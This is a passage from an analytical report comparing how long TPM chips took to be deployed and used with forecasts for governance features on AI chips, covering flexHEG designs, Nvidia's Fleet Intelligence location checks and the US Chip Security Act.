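Lane's argument also applies to servers. The NSA's *CSI Procurement Acceptance Testing Guide* describes the TPM in a server as typically an add-on that the buyer has to specify. *Securing Network-Booting Linux Systems at the Example of bwLehrpool and bwForCluster NEMO* (Moser, 2023) examines university computers that load their software over a network. In the data centre, outsiders could not reach the machines, and only a program with administrator rights could read the existing decryption key, so Moser concluded that a TPM would add little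 security and might raise the cost of the hardware. In the computer labs, he found provisioning the chips harder than setting up Secure Boot, because someone had to either carry the keys on a secure medium or trust an insecure network once.

The TPM is still relevant to virtual desktops, because the large cloud companies now give their virtual machines a software version of it. A self-encrypting drive can substitute for disk encryption but not for attestation, because it does not report to a network which software a laptop has started.

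Poor interoperability best fits what happened later. Microsoft controls both Windows and BitLocker, so it could make disk encryption work without waiting for anyone else. Cloud companies control the machines and run the verifiers. A company with laptops from Dell, HP and Lenovo depends on several firmware suppliers, each with its own log formats, and checking has stalled at companies like this. According to Unmitigated Risk, the remaining work requires no new technology. Firmware and operating-system vendors would have to publish signed measurements, and somebody would have to run a public log of them, translate the vendors' formats and offer verification as a service.

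Weak demand could explain the same pattern, since vendors have little reason to publish measurements that few customers check. Derek Brink of Aberdeen told Radcliff that slow adoption seemed to be a matter of "commitment and will" rather than immature technology. The NSA advised device owners to start asking vendors for these measurements, which suggests that many were not asking. If the big PC makers began publishing signed measurements with every firmware update and companies then started refusing altered laptops, that would show the missing measurements had been the obstacle. If companies still admitted every machine, the obstacle was that few of them had a strong enough reason to turn one away.

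## Which date counts as deployment

The TPM took anywhere from no time to at least 24 years to deploy, measured from IBM's first TPM laptop in April 2002, depending on which stage counts as deployment.

The same ambiguity affects forecasts about AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run AI models in data centres. Some researchers want these chips to have *governance features*, which are functions in the chip, its firmware or its software that let someone check or enforce a rule about the chip's use or location.

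### Five candidate dates

The *installed base* is all the machines in service at a given time, as opposed to those sold in a year. Three of the five dates below depend on it.

| Date | What has happened | For the TPM in business PCs | Years after April 2002 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specification | The design is public | 2003, for version 1.2 | 1 |
| First shipment | Buyers can get a machine with the chip | 2002, with version 1.1 | 0 |
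| Half equipped | Half the installed base contains the chip | About 2007 | About 5 |
| Half using it | Software on half the installed base relies on the chip for a real task | After 2011; no survey gives the date | More than 9 |
| Half checked | For half the installed base, someone acts on what the chip reports | Almost certainly not by April 2026 | At least 24 |

The date for "half equipped" is an estimate. Nearly every new commercial PC had a TPM by 2005. If companies replaced a fifth of their PCs each year from then on, half of their machines had one by the middle of 2007. A slower replacement cycle would move the date to 2008, and the TPM laptops sold before 2005 would move it earlier.

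A new TPM version can restart the count of years to deployment. The Trusted Computing Group published version 2.0 in 2013, and Lansweeper's 2021 audit found it switched on in just over half of business workstations. Version 2.0 therefore took at most eight years to reach that share, but the audit did not measure whether the chips were used.

The 50 percent threshold is only a convention, and it suits some purposes better than others. A company that protects the disks of half its laptops gets roughly half the benefit of protecting them all. The threshold suits a rule against secret AI training less well, because anyone who wants to break the rule will look for chips it does not cover. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. If a feature covered 99 percent of an installed base of one million chips, 10,000 would still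 be uncovered.

### The effective share

The dates are easier to compare when one number describes how far a feature has got. The *effective share* is the fraction of the installed base that has passed every stage:

effective share = equipped × switched on and provisioned × used × checked

Each factor is a share of the machines that passed the previous stage. "Used", for example, means the share of provisioned machines whose software relies on the chip. If all four factors are 80 percent, the effective share is 41 percent.

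At PwC, 95 percent of laptops had a TPM and about 57 percent of users had moved to it, so about 60 percent (57 ÷ 95) of the equipped laptops were using the chip. Multiplying the two percentages would give 54 percent, which is too low because both are shares of the whole installed base and the laptops without a chip would be counted twice.

The last factor applies only to features that report to someone else, so the effective share for disk encryption is the product of the first three.

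For AI chips, the new generation's share also depends on whether it is measured in chips or computing power. A new chip can do several times as much work as an old one, so the share of computing power rises faster.

The formula also shows which factor is worth improving. If 90 percent of machines have a chip and 2 percent of those use it, putting chips in the remaining machines raises the effective share from 1.8 to 2 percent, while doubling the rate of use to 4 percent raises it to 3.6 percent.

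### When delays add up

The *gap in use* is the difference between the share of machines that contain a feature and the share on which software uses it. The *lag in use* is the time from when a given share of machines contain the feature to when the same share use it. Adding the TPM's lag to an estimate of how long new chips take to spread is right only if the later work has to wait for the chips.

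Suppose designing a chip takes two years, replacing the old chips takes three, and writing the software and setting up a verifier takes four.

| When work on the software and verifier starts | Total time |
| --- | --- |
| With the chip's design | 5 years |
| When the first chips ship | 6 years |
| When new chips have replaced the old ones | 9 years |

In every row, replacement has to wait for the design, so the total includes both delays. The software work adds its full four years to the total only in the last row. In the first row it adds nothing, because it finishes while the chips are still spreading.

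The TPM's history is closest to the last row. The TCG published its protocols for certifying keys and its format for lists of good measurements long after most business PCs had the chip. Some of that delay was unavoidable, since nobody can publish good measurements for firmware that does not exist yet. But the TCG could have published the formats and protocols before there were hundreds of millions of chips. Most of the TPM's lag therefore came from the order of the work, and another industry could do it in a different order.

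### An illustration

In this example with invented numbers, the installed base of AI chips starts at one million and doubles every year, and no chips are retired. Every new chip has a governance feature from year 0 in one version and from year 3 in the other.

| Year | Chips in service | Equipped, if the hardware starts in year 0 | Equipped, if it starts in year 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 million | 0% | 0% |
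| 1 | 2 million | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 4 million | 75% | 0% |
| 3 | 8 million | 87.5% | 0% |
| 4 | 16 million | 93.8% | 50% |
| 5 | 32 million | 96.9% | 75% |
| 6 | 64 million | 98.4% | 87.5% |

By year 3, seven of the eight million chips have the feature. If owners use it on only 2 percent of them, roughly the upper end of what Sprague told Dark Reading about TPMs, the effective share is small:

87.5% × 2% = 1.75%

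Now suppose that a software update in year 3 turns the feature on in 90 percent of the equipped chips, and that the software and the verifier are ready:

87.5% × 90% = 78.75%, or about 79%

The share of machines with a chip passed half in year 1, and the share using one passed half in year 3, so use lagged by two years. Without the update, use would never have reached half.

If chips with the feature first ship in year 3, the effective share reaches 79 percent in year 6, even if the feature runs on 90 percent of those chips from the beginning. The early start therefore saves three years. If chip makers only start designing the feature in year 3, and the design takes one to four years, the share reaches 79 percent between year 7 and year 10.

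The two versions reach the same percentage, but the early start leaves one million chips without the feature in year 3, while the late start leaves eight million in year 6. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give this as a reason for urgency in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, because the longer development takes, the more chips will lack such mechanisms, and those chips are harder to govern.

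The result depends heavily on growth. If the installed base grew by 25 percent a year, the early start would have equipped only 49 percent of chips by year 3 and would need more than nine years to reach 87.5 percent. Retirement raises the share, because the oldest chips lack the feature. If some of those chips left the count because someone hid them, the true share would be lower than the measured one.

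### Where estimates for AI chips stop counting

Most estimates for AI chips end when the hardware is finished or installed.

Petrie and Aarne (2025) give the most explicit timeline in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They propose a design called flexHEG, which adds a tamper-resistant enclosure and a separate processor that checks whether the AI chip's work follows agreed rules. They roughly estimate that building this into all leading chips would take one to four years. Using an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute, they then allow 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new generation's launch for the old one to stop being useful for the most advanced AI development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, from when the chip maker begins active work to when the new hardware has displaced the old.

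Petrie and Aarne's replacement time agrees with the illustration. If the installed base doubles yearly, new chips make up 85 percent of it after 2.7 years and 93 percent after 3.9. They warn that slower growth would lengthen the replacement time.

A companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), uses "comprehensive deployment" to mean a requirement that all chips above some performance threshold include flexHEG capabilities. Chips meet this requirement if they have the capabilities, whether or not any rule is running on them.

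*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, stops the count even earlier, estimating 18 months to 4 years for leading firms to finish the technical work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the same range and adds four years for "sufficiently widespread deployment", for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. "Widespread" could mean widely installed or widely used, and the TPM shows that a feature can be installed far more widely than it is used.

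The forecasting post *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* estimates that, starting from early 2026, it will take three to seven years to develop fully tamper-proof hardware and another three to five to replace the chips in major data centres, or 6 to 12 years in total. The estimate includes no time for checking that the hardware is "properly installed and activated", which the post lists as a separate governance challenge.

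Two other works set a stricter test. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, expects the share of ungoverned computing to fall if new chips ship with attestation "and are subject to governance protocols". On that definition, a chip that nobody checks is still ungoverned. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states cannot yet verify one another's compliance with an agreement's rules about computations in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. One of their schemes includes a data centre, jointly verified by the parties, that can run checks without exposing private information, so the verifier is part of the plan.

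| Source | Estimate | What ends the count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS | 1.5 to 4 years | Chip makers finish the technical work |
| Petrie and Aarne | 3.7 to 7.9 years | New chips displace old ones in frontier development |
| Ansari | 5.5 to 8 years | "Sufficiently widespread deployment" |
| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* | 6 to 12 years | Major data centres have replaced their chips |
| Harack and colleagues | About 5 years | States can verify rules for data centres |

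The figure from Harack and colleagues covers the most stages but is far from the longest. They assume serious effort from the start, and their scheme relies on separate verification hardware in data centres, which does not have to wait for a new generation of AI chips. The estimates also assume different levels of security. For both reasons, the table does not show who is more optimistic.

### The case that counting shipments understates deployment time

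The argument runs as follows.

1. A governance feature affects what people do with chips only when software uses it and, for features that produce reports, when someone acts on them.
2. A shipment count records only that the chips contain the feature.
3. The later stages take additional time.
4. Many estimates for AI chips stop at shipment or replacement.
5. Those estimates are therefore too short if the question is when the feature will have an effect.

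Few people would dispute the first two premises, and the estimates above support the fourth. The third is the weakest because additional time is not inevitable, although the TPM is strong evidence for it. Half of business PCs probably had the chip four years before Sprague estimated its use at 1 to 2 percent.

For some features, the shipment date is a good measure of deployment. CNAS notes that mechanisms on the iPhone's chips prevent owners from installing unauthorised applications. Apple controls the phone, the operating system and the rules for applications, so it can finish every stage of deployment before the phone reaches its first customer.

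The off-switch in Petrie's paper would also be in use from the first day a chip works. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits that count down an allowance and block essential operations when it reaches zero. The allowance would start at zero whenever the chip powers on, so the chip would do no useful work until someone sent it a signed licence.

Even so, the feature could fail at the last stage. If the authority signed every request without checking who was asking, the rate of use would be 100 percent, but the authority would have no control over anyone. Petrie does not specify how the authority decides which requests to sign.

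### The case that unused hardware is valuable

The opposing argument concerns preparation.

1. Nobody can add built-in hardware to a chip after its manufacture.
2. Equipping most of the installed base therefore takes years.
3. Turning on a feature that chips already have takes much less time.
4. Governments may suddenly want the feature, and cannot predict when.
5. Including the feature costs little compared with the chips.
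6. It is therefore worth including before anyone plans to use it.

CNAS argues that once the most powerful chips must contain the security features, "they need not be used immediately", because they would allow a rapid response later. O'Gara and colleagues similarly want researchers to create tools that developers and governments "can choose to use (or not use) in the future".

The cost premise is plausible for simple circuits. Petrie estimates that one security block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need fewer than 400 million. They would take up about 0.5 percent of the area of Nvidia's H100, an AI chip with 80 billion transistors. Tamper-resistant enclosures would cost more and could interfere with cooling and repairs.

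A small cost can still exceed the benefit if the feature is unlikely to be needed. Suppose that it adds 1 percent to the price of the chips, there is a 10 percent chance that a government will want it while they are in service, and a 50 percent chance that it will then work:

1% ÷ (10% × 50%) = 20%

Having the feature ready would then need to be worth at least a fifth of the price of the chips. That may be easy to meet if the alternative is years without any way to enforce a treaty, but someone who thinks a treaty has a 1 percent chance would need a benefit worth twice the price of the chips.

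The premise about adding hardware later also needs a qualification, because there are other ways to govern old chips. Chip makers can send firmware updates, and Petrie considers a firmware off-switch the fastest to deploy. According to Petrie and Aarne, third parties might also attach components to existing machines, for example by replacing the network card. Both methods are less secure than built-in hardware. An attacker with the chip in hand may be able to disturb its voltage while it checks the firmware's signature, and so load different firmware. Built-in hardware should therefore be compared with these substitutes. Installing it early is most useful against determined attackers, and less useful for rules that most owners are willing to follow.

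### Why both can be true

A forecaster can learn when a rule will begin to have an effect by counting the chips on which the feature is in use. If a government wants to know how quickly it could enforce a rule it has not yet adopted, it can count all the chips equipped with the feature.

In the illustration, the correct answer to the forecaster at the start of year 3 is 1.75 percent, and the correct answer to the government is 79 percent as soon as the update arrives. It would be badly wrong to give the forecaster 87.5 percent, or to tell the government that the hardware was worthless because only 2 percent of owners used it.

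An unused TPM has some value because it can be turned on later. From 2021, firmware updates turned on TPM 2.0 in home PCs, so owners who installed an update did not have to buy a new PC to get a TPM.

But switching on a TPM 1.2 was much slower, because someone had to be at each machine. A government that wants the option to act quickly must therefore make sure the feature can be switched on without a visit to each machine.

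It must also consider who will install the update. A figure of 90 percent is plausible if owners don't mind the rule or don't notice it, but owners who would lose something from it will refuse. CNAS's answer is a security module that blocks the chip unless its firmware is up to date. That module would have to be running before the government needed it, so this option is available only for a feature already partly in use.

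The verifier matters just as much, so a government that prepares only the hardware is only partly prepared to use the option. If the update works as planned but the authority can check reports from only one chip in ten, the effective share falls from 79 to about 8 percent.

### Shelf life

An unused feature can become obsolete before anyone wants it. In 2021 Microsoft announced that Windows 11 would require TPM 2.0, which ruled out every version 1.2 chip, including those that still worked perfectly.

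Whether a chip is too old depends on the rule. In 2014 the Department of Defense told its offices to buy devices with version 1.2 or later, but a version 1.2 chip would have failed Microsoft's test seven years later. Someone who installs a feature now to meet a future rule has to guess what that rule will require.

The illustration shows what a wrong guess costs. Suppose that the rule in year 3 accepts only a new version, which has been in all chips since year 2. Four of the eight million chips qualify, and the update turns on 90 percent of them:

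50% × 90% = 45%

The early start still helps, but it produces 45 percent instead of 79. If the rule required a version that had not shipped yet, the seven million equipped chips would contribute nothing.

Fast growth limits the damage because many of the installed chips are always new. In the doubling example, a new version reaches half of the installed base in a year. At 25 percent growth without retirements, it would reach 20 percent.

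Chips also wear out or become uneconomic. O'Gara and colleagues assume that AI chips last around three years. A government that requires the feature for a single generation therefore has about three years to use it. To keep the option, it has to require the feature in every later generation, so owners pay for it each time.

Features that accept updates should last longer. In the flexHEG design, authorised parties can change the rules that the processor checks. This would help when a new rule needs a different calculation on data the processor can already see, but an update can't give the chip a sensor or a stronger enclosure.

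### Keys from the factory

In Petrie's main design, the chip maker builds the authority's public key into the circuit itself, so that nobody can change it by accident or on purpose. Only the holder of the matching private key can sign licences. The parties therefore have to choose that holder before they manufacture the chips, even if no government wants the feature yet.

Suppose several countries create an international authority in year 3. The seven million chips already in service accept licences only from whoever held the key in year 0, perhaps the manufacturer or one government. The original holder could hand over the key, but the other countries would have to trust that it had not kept a copy. Or it could sign licences on the new authority's behalf, but the authority would then depend on the original holder. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate before anyone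 can use the keys. That would help, provided the countries had agreed on the parties by year 0.

Petrie and Aarne allow more flexibility. Their processor accepts an update if enough of the stakeholders named in advance approve it, and an update could change who approves later ones. The countries could then transfer control in year 3, but only with the consent of the original stakeholders.

Attestation has a similar problem. An update can make a chip generate a new signing key, but the verifier then has to find out whether a real chip or a program imitating one holds that key. The usual proof is a certificate for a key that the chip has had since manufacture, which can easily be lost, as happened when IT departments wiped the disks of early TPM laptops. If a manufacturer skips certification because nobody is using the feature yet, an update can't reliably make up for it later.

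### Faults that appear only in use

An unused feature has not been tested by everyday use or a serious attack. TPMs differed between makers, and some of the differences could not be corrected after the chips left the factory, but this was manageable while few programs depended on TPMs. A government that switched on an unused feature in millions of AI chips together would discover such faults all at once.

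False alarms are a likely example. O'Gara and colleagues point out that even a very low rate can cause trouble in a cluster of thousands of chips. Suppose a tamper sensor gives one false alarm per chip every 10,000 days. A cluster of 100,000 chips would then have ten false alarms a day. If each one shut down a chip, the operator would soon demand that the government turn the feature off again.

Waiting also favours attackers. O'Gara and colleagues observe that the longer chips are in service, the more time adversaries have to look for ways around their security. While the feature is idle, an attacker who owns a chip can study it, but defenders learn little because nobody has a reason to attack it yet. CNAS recommends paying researchers to find flaws in today's chips and relying on the features first in less hostile settings. It also warns that makers of commercial security features don't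 typically design them to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access.

A small amount of use can reveal many of these faults early. In the false-alarm example, a trial on 1,000 chips would produce about one alarm every ten days, enough to measure the rate within a few months. In year 3 of the illustration, only 2 percent of equipped chips are in use, but those 140,000 chips would be more than enough to show whether it was safe to switch on the rest.

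## How far the TPM record applies to AI chips

Nvidia already has something close to such a trial. On 30 November 2026, it announced that its Fleet Intelligence software covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of AI chip it sells). Customers can use it to show US officials which chips they have and where, so the software is an early example of a governance feature that people use.

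### The features on today's chips

Fleet Intelligence relies on a small open-source program that customers install on their servers. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the program reads data about each GPU without changing anything and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. On Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it can also collect attestations, which confirm that the hardware is genuine and its configuration intact. On the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, it only monitors the GPUs.

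Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, told Transformer for its article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that modern GPUs have a feature for proving their identity cryptographically. According to the article, researchers have demonstrated the feature on the H100 for security purposes. Nvidia's own service apparently doesn't use it on that generation, even though Nvidia makes both the chip and the software.

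Confidential computing is a separate mode that encrypts an AI model and its data while the chip processes them, so that the company running the server cannot read them. The operator has to turn the mode on, and a chip that supports it may never use it.

| Feature | What it does | Stage on Nvidia's chips, late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity key | Lets a chip prove which chip it is | Provisioned; used where software asks for the proof |
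| Attestation | Reports, with a signature, on the hardware and its configuration | Used on some Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips |
| Confidential computing | Hides a customer's data from the server's operator | Present; used where an operator selects it |
| Location checking | Estimates where a chip is | Used on some of the chips in Fleet Intelligence; few signs that anyone acts on the results |

Other makers' chips may be at different stages, and a rule for AI chips in general would have to cover them too.

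### How a chip can prove where it is

Grunewald describes a method that combines the identity key with a stopwatch. Suppose a chip is supposed to be in Malaysia. A trusted server at a known place nearby, called a landmark server, sends it a message. The chip signs its reply, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

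greatest possible distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond

A chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds is no more than 1,000 kilometres from it. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip in Shenzhen would take at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur.

A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near, but a slow one proves little, because a congested network also causes delays. Without the signature, any computer in Malaysia could answer on behalf of a chip in China. An attacker who extracted a chip's key could also defeat the check by putting the key in a Malaysian computer.

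How hard such an attack would be is one of the main uncertainties about relying on current chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats built-in chip security as one of six approaches that states could combine to check an agreement, and concludes that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested. Today's features are reasonable to use for catching a reseller who moves chips for profit, but relying on them alone against a government would be much riskier.

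### What the figure of 100,000 covers

Nvidia counted GPUs and did not give the number of customers, so the total could come from one very large operator or hundreds of small ones.

NVIDIA also did not say how many data-centre GPUs its customers have in service. If they have ten million, which is only an assumption, the 100,000 GPUs on Fleet Intelligence are 1 percent of the total. If they have five million, the share is 2 percent, which matches Sprague's estimate for TPMs. But Sprague made his estimate about nine years after the first TPM laptop, while Fleet Intelligence became generally available, for free, only in May 2026, as Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported. Fleet Intelligence passed 100,000 GPUs less than seven months later, whereas PwC took about two years to reach 85,000 TPM users.

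Somebody has probably checked the location of fewer chips than run the software. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* notes that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses it.

The enrolled chips are also a self-selected sample. When Nvidia announced the service in December 2025, it was opt-in, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* observed that this might limit its use against smugglers. A company that plans to send its GPUs to China can choose not to install the program. While enrolment is voluntary, a chip's absence is not evidence of smuggling, because most honest customers haven't enrolled either. If every foreign buyer had to enrol, a chip that never reported would be suspicious.

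Nvidia is moving towards requiring customers to use its software. By November 2026, Southeast Asian computing providers had to enrol to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, a status that brings preferred access to scarce chips, according to Tom's Hardware, which cites Bloomberg. Nvidia then announced that it would require the software at all *neoclouds* (companies whose main business is renting out AI computing) outside the United States. It gave no start date and did not explain how it would check locations during audits, TecnoAndroid reports. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia disclosed no penalty for customers who fail to comply. The requirement should increase use quickly, but it is not yet clear who will act on a bad result.

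### Testing the analogy

A forecaster who expects AI chips to repeat the TPM's history has to accept four premises:

1. Makers are building security features into AI chips before most buyers have a use for them.
2. TPMs were in most business PCs for years before more than a few percent of them were in use.
3. The main causes were the switched-off default, missing software, missing verifiers and owners' weak interest.
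4. The same causes affect AI chips.

The first premise fits identity keys better than it fits the rest. An operator might want Fleet Intelligence for its own purposes, because it also monitors power use and temperature. The second premise is accurate as a description, although the percentage is uncertain.

The causes in the third premise are not equally important. Attestation stayed rare even after TPMs came switched on, so a forecaster who mainly blames low use on TPMs being off by default will be too optimistic about AI chips that ship with every security feature on.

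The fourth is the weakest, because Nvidia's chips already have software and a service to receive the reports. Whether the lag will be shorter depends on how the two industries differ.

Hundreds of millions of people and companies owned PCs, but a few large operators own a big part of the world's AI chips. With the common arrangement of eight GPUs per server, 100,000 GPUs need 12,500 servers, and an operator can install a program on all of them from one place, without anyone pressing a key at each machine. This shortens the delay in switching on, provisioning and using a security feature. Concentrated ownership helps much less with smuggling, because smugglers often work through small shell companies. Grunewald told Transformer that smuggled shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000 at once.

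Unlike the makers of some early TPMs, Nvidia can send new firmware and software to chips that its customers already have. It could probably extend attestation to Hopper chips with such an update, since the H100 already has the identity feature. Updates shorten the lag only where the owner installs them.

**Maintenance.** A laptop's owner had no reason to look at the TPM, whereas data-centre operators watch their GPUs constantly because a failure costs money. Nvidia's *Requirements for AI Clouds* also sets standards for its cloud partners on security, telemetry and fleet management. A location check that comes with tools operators already want will spread faster than one they have to install separately. The same concern for reliability could slow the last stage, because operators will resist any rule that shuts down chips after a false alarm.

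PC attestation needed several suppliers to cooperate, but Nvidia designs the GPU, writes its software and runs the service that receives the attestation reports. That should considerably shorten the lag between installing the feature and using it. The drawback is a conflict of interest, since Nvidia earns money from the sales under review.

Most owners of idle TPMs were indifferent to the chip, but a smuggler of AI chips has a strong reason to defeat a location check and may never update the firmware or connect the chip to the internet. For such owners, the lag between installation and use could be indefinite. The TPM's history can't be used to estimate that lag, because few people had anything to gain by keeping their TPM from working.

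The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI computing, shows how difficult the last stage can be. According to Tom's Hardware, the nonprofit C4ADS linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to the company, and US and Singaporean authorities have spent more than a year investigating suspected diversion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended the relationship and said Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's GPUs. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. If every chip was where it should be, a signed record that outsiders could examine would have been better evidence than Huang's statement.

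For cooperative customers, a delay of months or a few years seems more likely than the TPM's nine years. Nvidia's offer of partner status works much as Microsoft's certification rule did for TPM 2.0. Microsoft's rule got chips switched on but did not create verifiers for PCs, and a partner rule likewise will not ensure that anyone acts when a GPU fails to report.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a US bill, can be used to check which stage of deployment lawmakers ask for. Senator Tom Cotton and a group of House members introduced it in May 2025. It aims to detect AI chips that smugglers divert to countries such as China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*.

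Its supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate's version included it, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it. On 4 December, Eastland reported for Bloomberg that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the measure needed, had agreed to include it in the final package. That made the Act likely to become law, but congressional leaders had not yet released the package, and Congress still had to pass it.

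The final wording was not public either. Eastland's sources described the changes to the three chip bills in the package as minimal. The most detailed recent guide is a House version dated 28 June, though the final text may differ. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would have the Commerce Department require exported AI chips to be "secured by" a mechanism that "enables reliable verification" of whether they have gone to a forbidden destination.

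The original Chip Security Act bill required chips to be "outfitted with" security mechanisms. A July 2025 revision changed this to "secured by", as the edits in the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) show. The change matters because the new wording doesn't require anything in or on the chip, so an inspector who visits the building can secure an unmodified chip.

### Whether audits would be enough

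On-site audits would count as a "chip security mechanism" under the June text. Huizenga's definition of the term includes physical security as well as hardware, firmware and software.

| Mechanism | What the chip has to do | Who does the checking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Periodic on-site audits or inventories | Nothing | An inspector who counts the chips |
| Periodic "attestations" by a company | Nothing | The company, which certifies that it still controls every chip |
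| Location checks through a landmark server | Answer with a signed reply | Whoever runs the server |
| Another method that Commerce approves | Depends on the method | Depends on the method |

In the bill, "attestation" means a company's assurance, not a signed report from a chip. A reader thinking of TPMs could easily confuse the two.

The June text does not specify a single stage of deployment. A location check needs a chip that has passed the first four stages, but an audit can skip to the last because a person looks for the chip and can report it missing. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) interpreted the committee's version the same way and expected the mechanisms to include on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers. FDD Action's *Support H.R. 3447, the Chip Security Act, and Other Measures* (2026), an appeal to lawmakers from supporters,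 had said that the Act would make chip manufacturers adopt "technical security measures". Commerce might choose to require such measures, but the June text does not oblige it to.

Commerce would decide whether an exporter could use audits, and could set different requirements for different regions and companies. To allow audits, it would have to judge that they make reliable verification possible. Their weakness is the time between visits. If an inspector comes every 90 days and a chip disappears at a random moment, the average delay before anyone notices is 45 days, compared with half a day for a daily location check.

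Staffing is another difficulty. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would add work for ten full-time employees at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that enforces export controls. They would handle regulations, licences, unlicensed exporters and reports, and the estimate does not mention inspectors. If Commerce relied on audits, exporters or outside firms would probably have to do most of them.

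Commerce would also have reasons to prefer signals from the chip. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), summarising reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes this as the hardest option to evade and adds that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre, found it the cheapest.

### What the deadlines measure

If the president signed the June text on 31 December 2026, its main deadlines would fall as follows.

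| Deadline | Date | What has to happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 210 days | July 2027 | Commerce reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | September 2027 | Commerce publishes draft rules |
| 1 year | December 2027 | Commerce issues the final rule and requires a mechanism for exported chips |
| 2 years | December 2028 | Commerce reports on possible improvements, and again in each of the next three years |
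| Up to 2 years after an assessment | As late as December 2030 for the first one | Commerce may require the improved mechanisms |

All of these deadlines apply to the government. The one-year date comes closest to measuring deployment, but it marks only when a requirement exists and doesn't set a share of chips that must have a working mechanism by then. A forecaster who recorded December 2027 as the deployment date would repeat the mistake of dating TPM deployment from the Defense Department's 2007 purchasing rule.

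The first requirement could still take effect quickly, because Commerce would have to use techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law. The June text also would not direct Commerce to require a location check that needs hardware changes. Existing chips could qualify with new software, so the requirement would not have to wait for a new generation of chips.

The requirement would not reach every chip, because it applies only to products that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. It seems to leave out chips that are already abroad unless their owners move them, and it excludes chips in the United States. That is sensible for a law against smuggling, but it would leave a large part of the installed base uncovered if the goal were to find secret AI training anywhere in the world.

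The risk that the feature will be installed but unused, as with TPMs, is greatest after the rule takes effect. A mechanism that "enables" verification could satisfy the wording even if nobody followed up the results. The final rule "may" include a duty to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. If Commerce leaves that duty out, a chip could miss every location check without the government knowing. Making the duty compulsory would do more to ensure that the feature is relied on than another year of work on the chip.

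Commerce could, on its own initiative, check a chip's location, keep a record of each chip's location and user, and demand the information it needs from companies. But the June text leaves the use of these powers up to the department, and the Congressional Budget Office expected very few additional people or companies to face penalties.

### Whether the chips can do it

House Foreign Affairs Committee chairman Brian Mast argued that a country exporting advanced chips needs confidence that they will not reach the Chinese military (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). The committee's unanimous vote to advance the act shows that members of both parties accepted this aim, but it is weaker evidence that the technology works.

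The Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia among its members, objected in March 2026 that the requirements were new, untested and potentially unworkable. According to Infobae, Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical conversations, in effect, that of course they could do it, but that they never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

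Foster's account alone would not settle much, because it comes from one participant with an interest in the bill. Nvidia's later conduct supports part of it. Nvidia requires foreign customers to adopt location-verification software, so it evidently believes the software can locate chips whose owners cooperate. The industry's objection remains serious for owners who do not cooperate, since Fleet Intelligence has mostly run on volunteers' machines. Foster and the industry may have been answering different questions. The objection has little force against audits, which the June text allows and which require no new technology.

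Others question how much the Act would achieve even if the checks worked. Nvidia told MIT Technology Review that the diversion that authorities and journalists had found was insignificant, "a drop in the ocean" beside the computing capacity China already has. It is hard to call the diversion insignificant when a Financial Times investigation, cited by Transformer, found that $1 billion of Nvidia chips had entered China in three months. The comparison with China's total capacity could still be right, because nobody outside China can measure that capacity well.

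A location check also cannot show who is using a chip. A company can rent computing power abroad without importing any components, as TecnoAndroid points out. The Commerce Department addressed this separately in rules on remote access that took effect on 19 November 2026.

Any channel that reports on a chip also gives attackers another target, so the June text requires Commerce to examine whether each method it assesses would slow the chips or introduce new vulnerabilities. The text does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or anything else that might hinder a chip's functions. So if a location check shows that a chip is in the wrong country, the chip keeps working, and the remedy is an investigation, a penalty or a refused licence.

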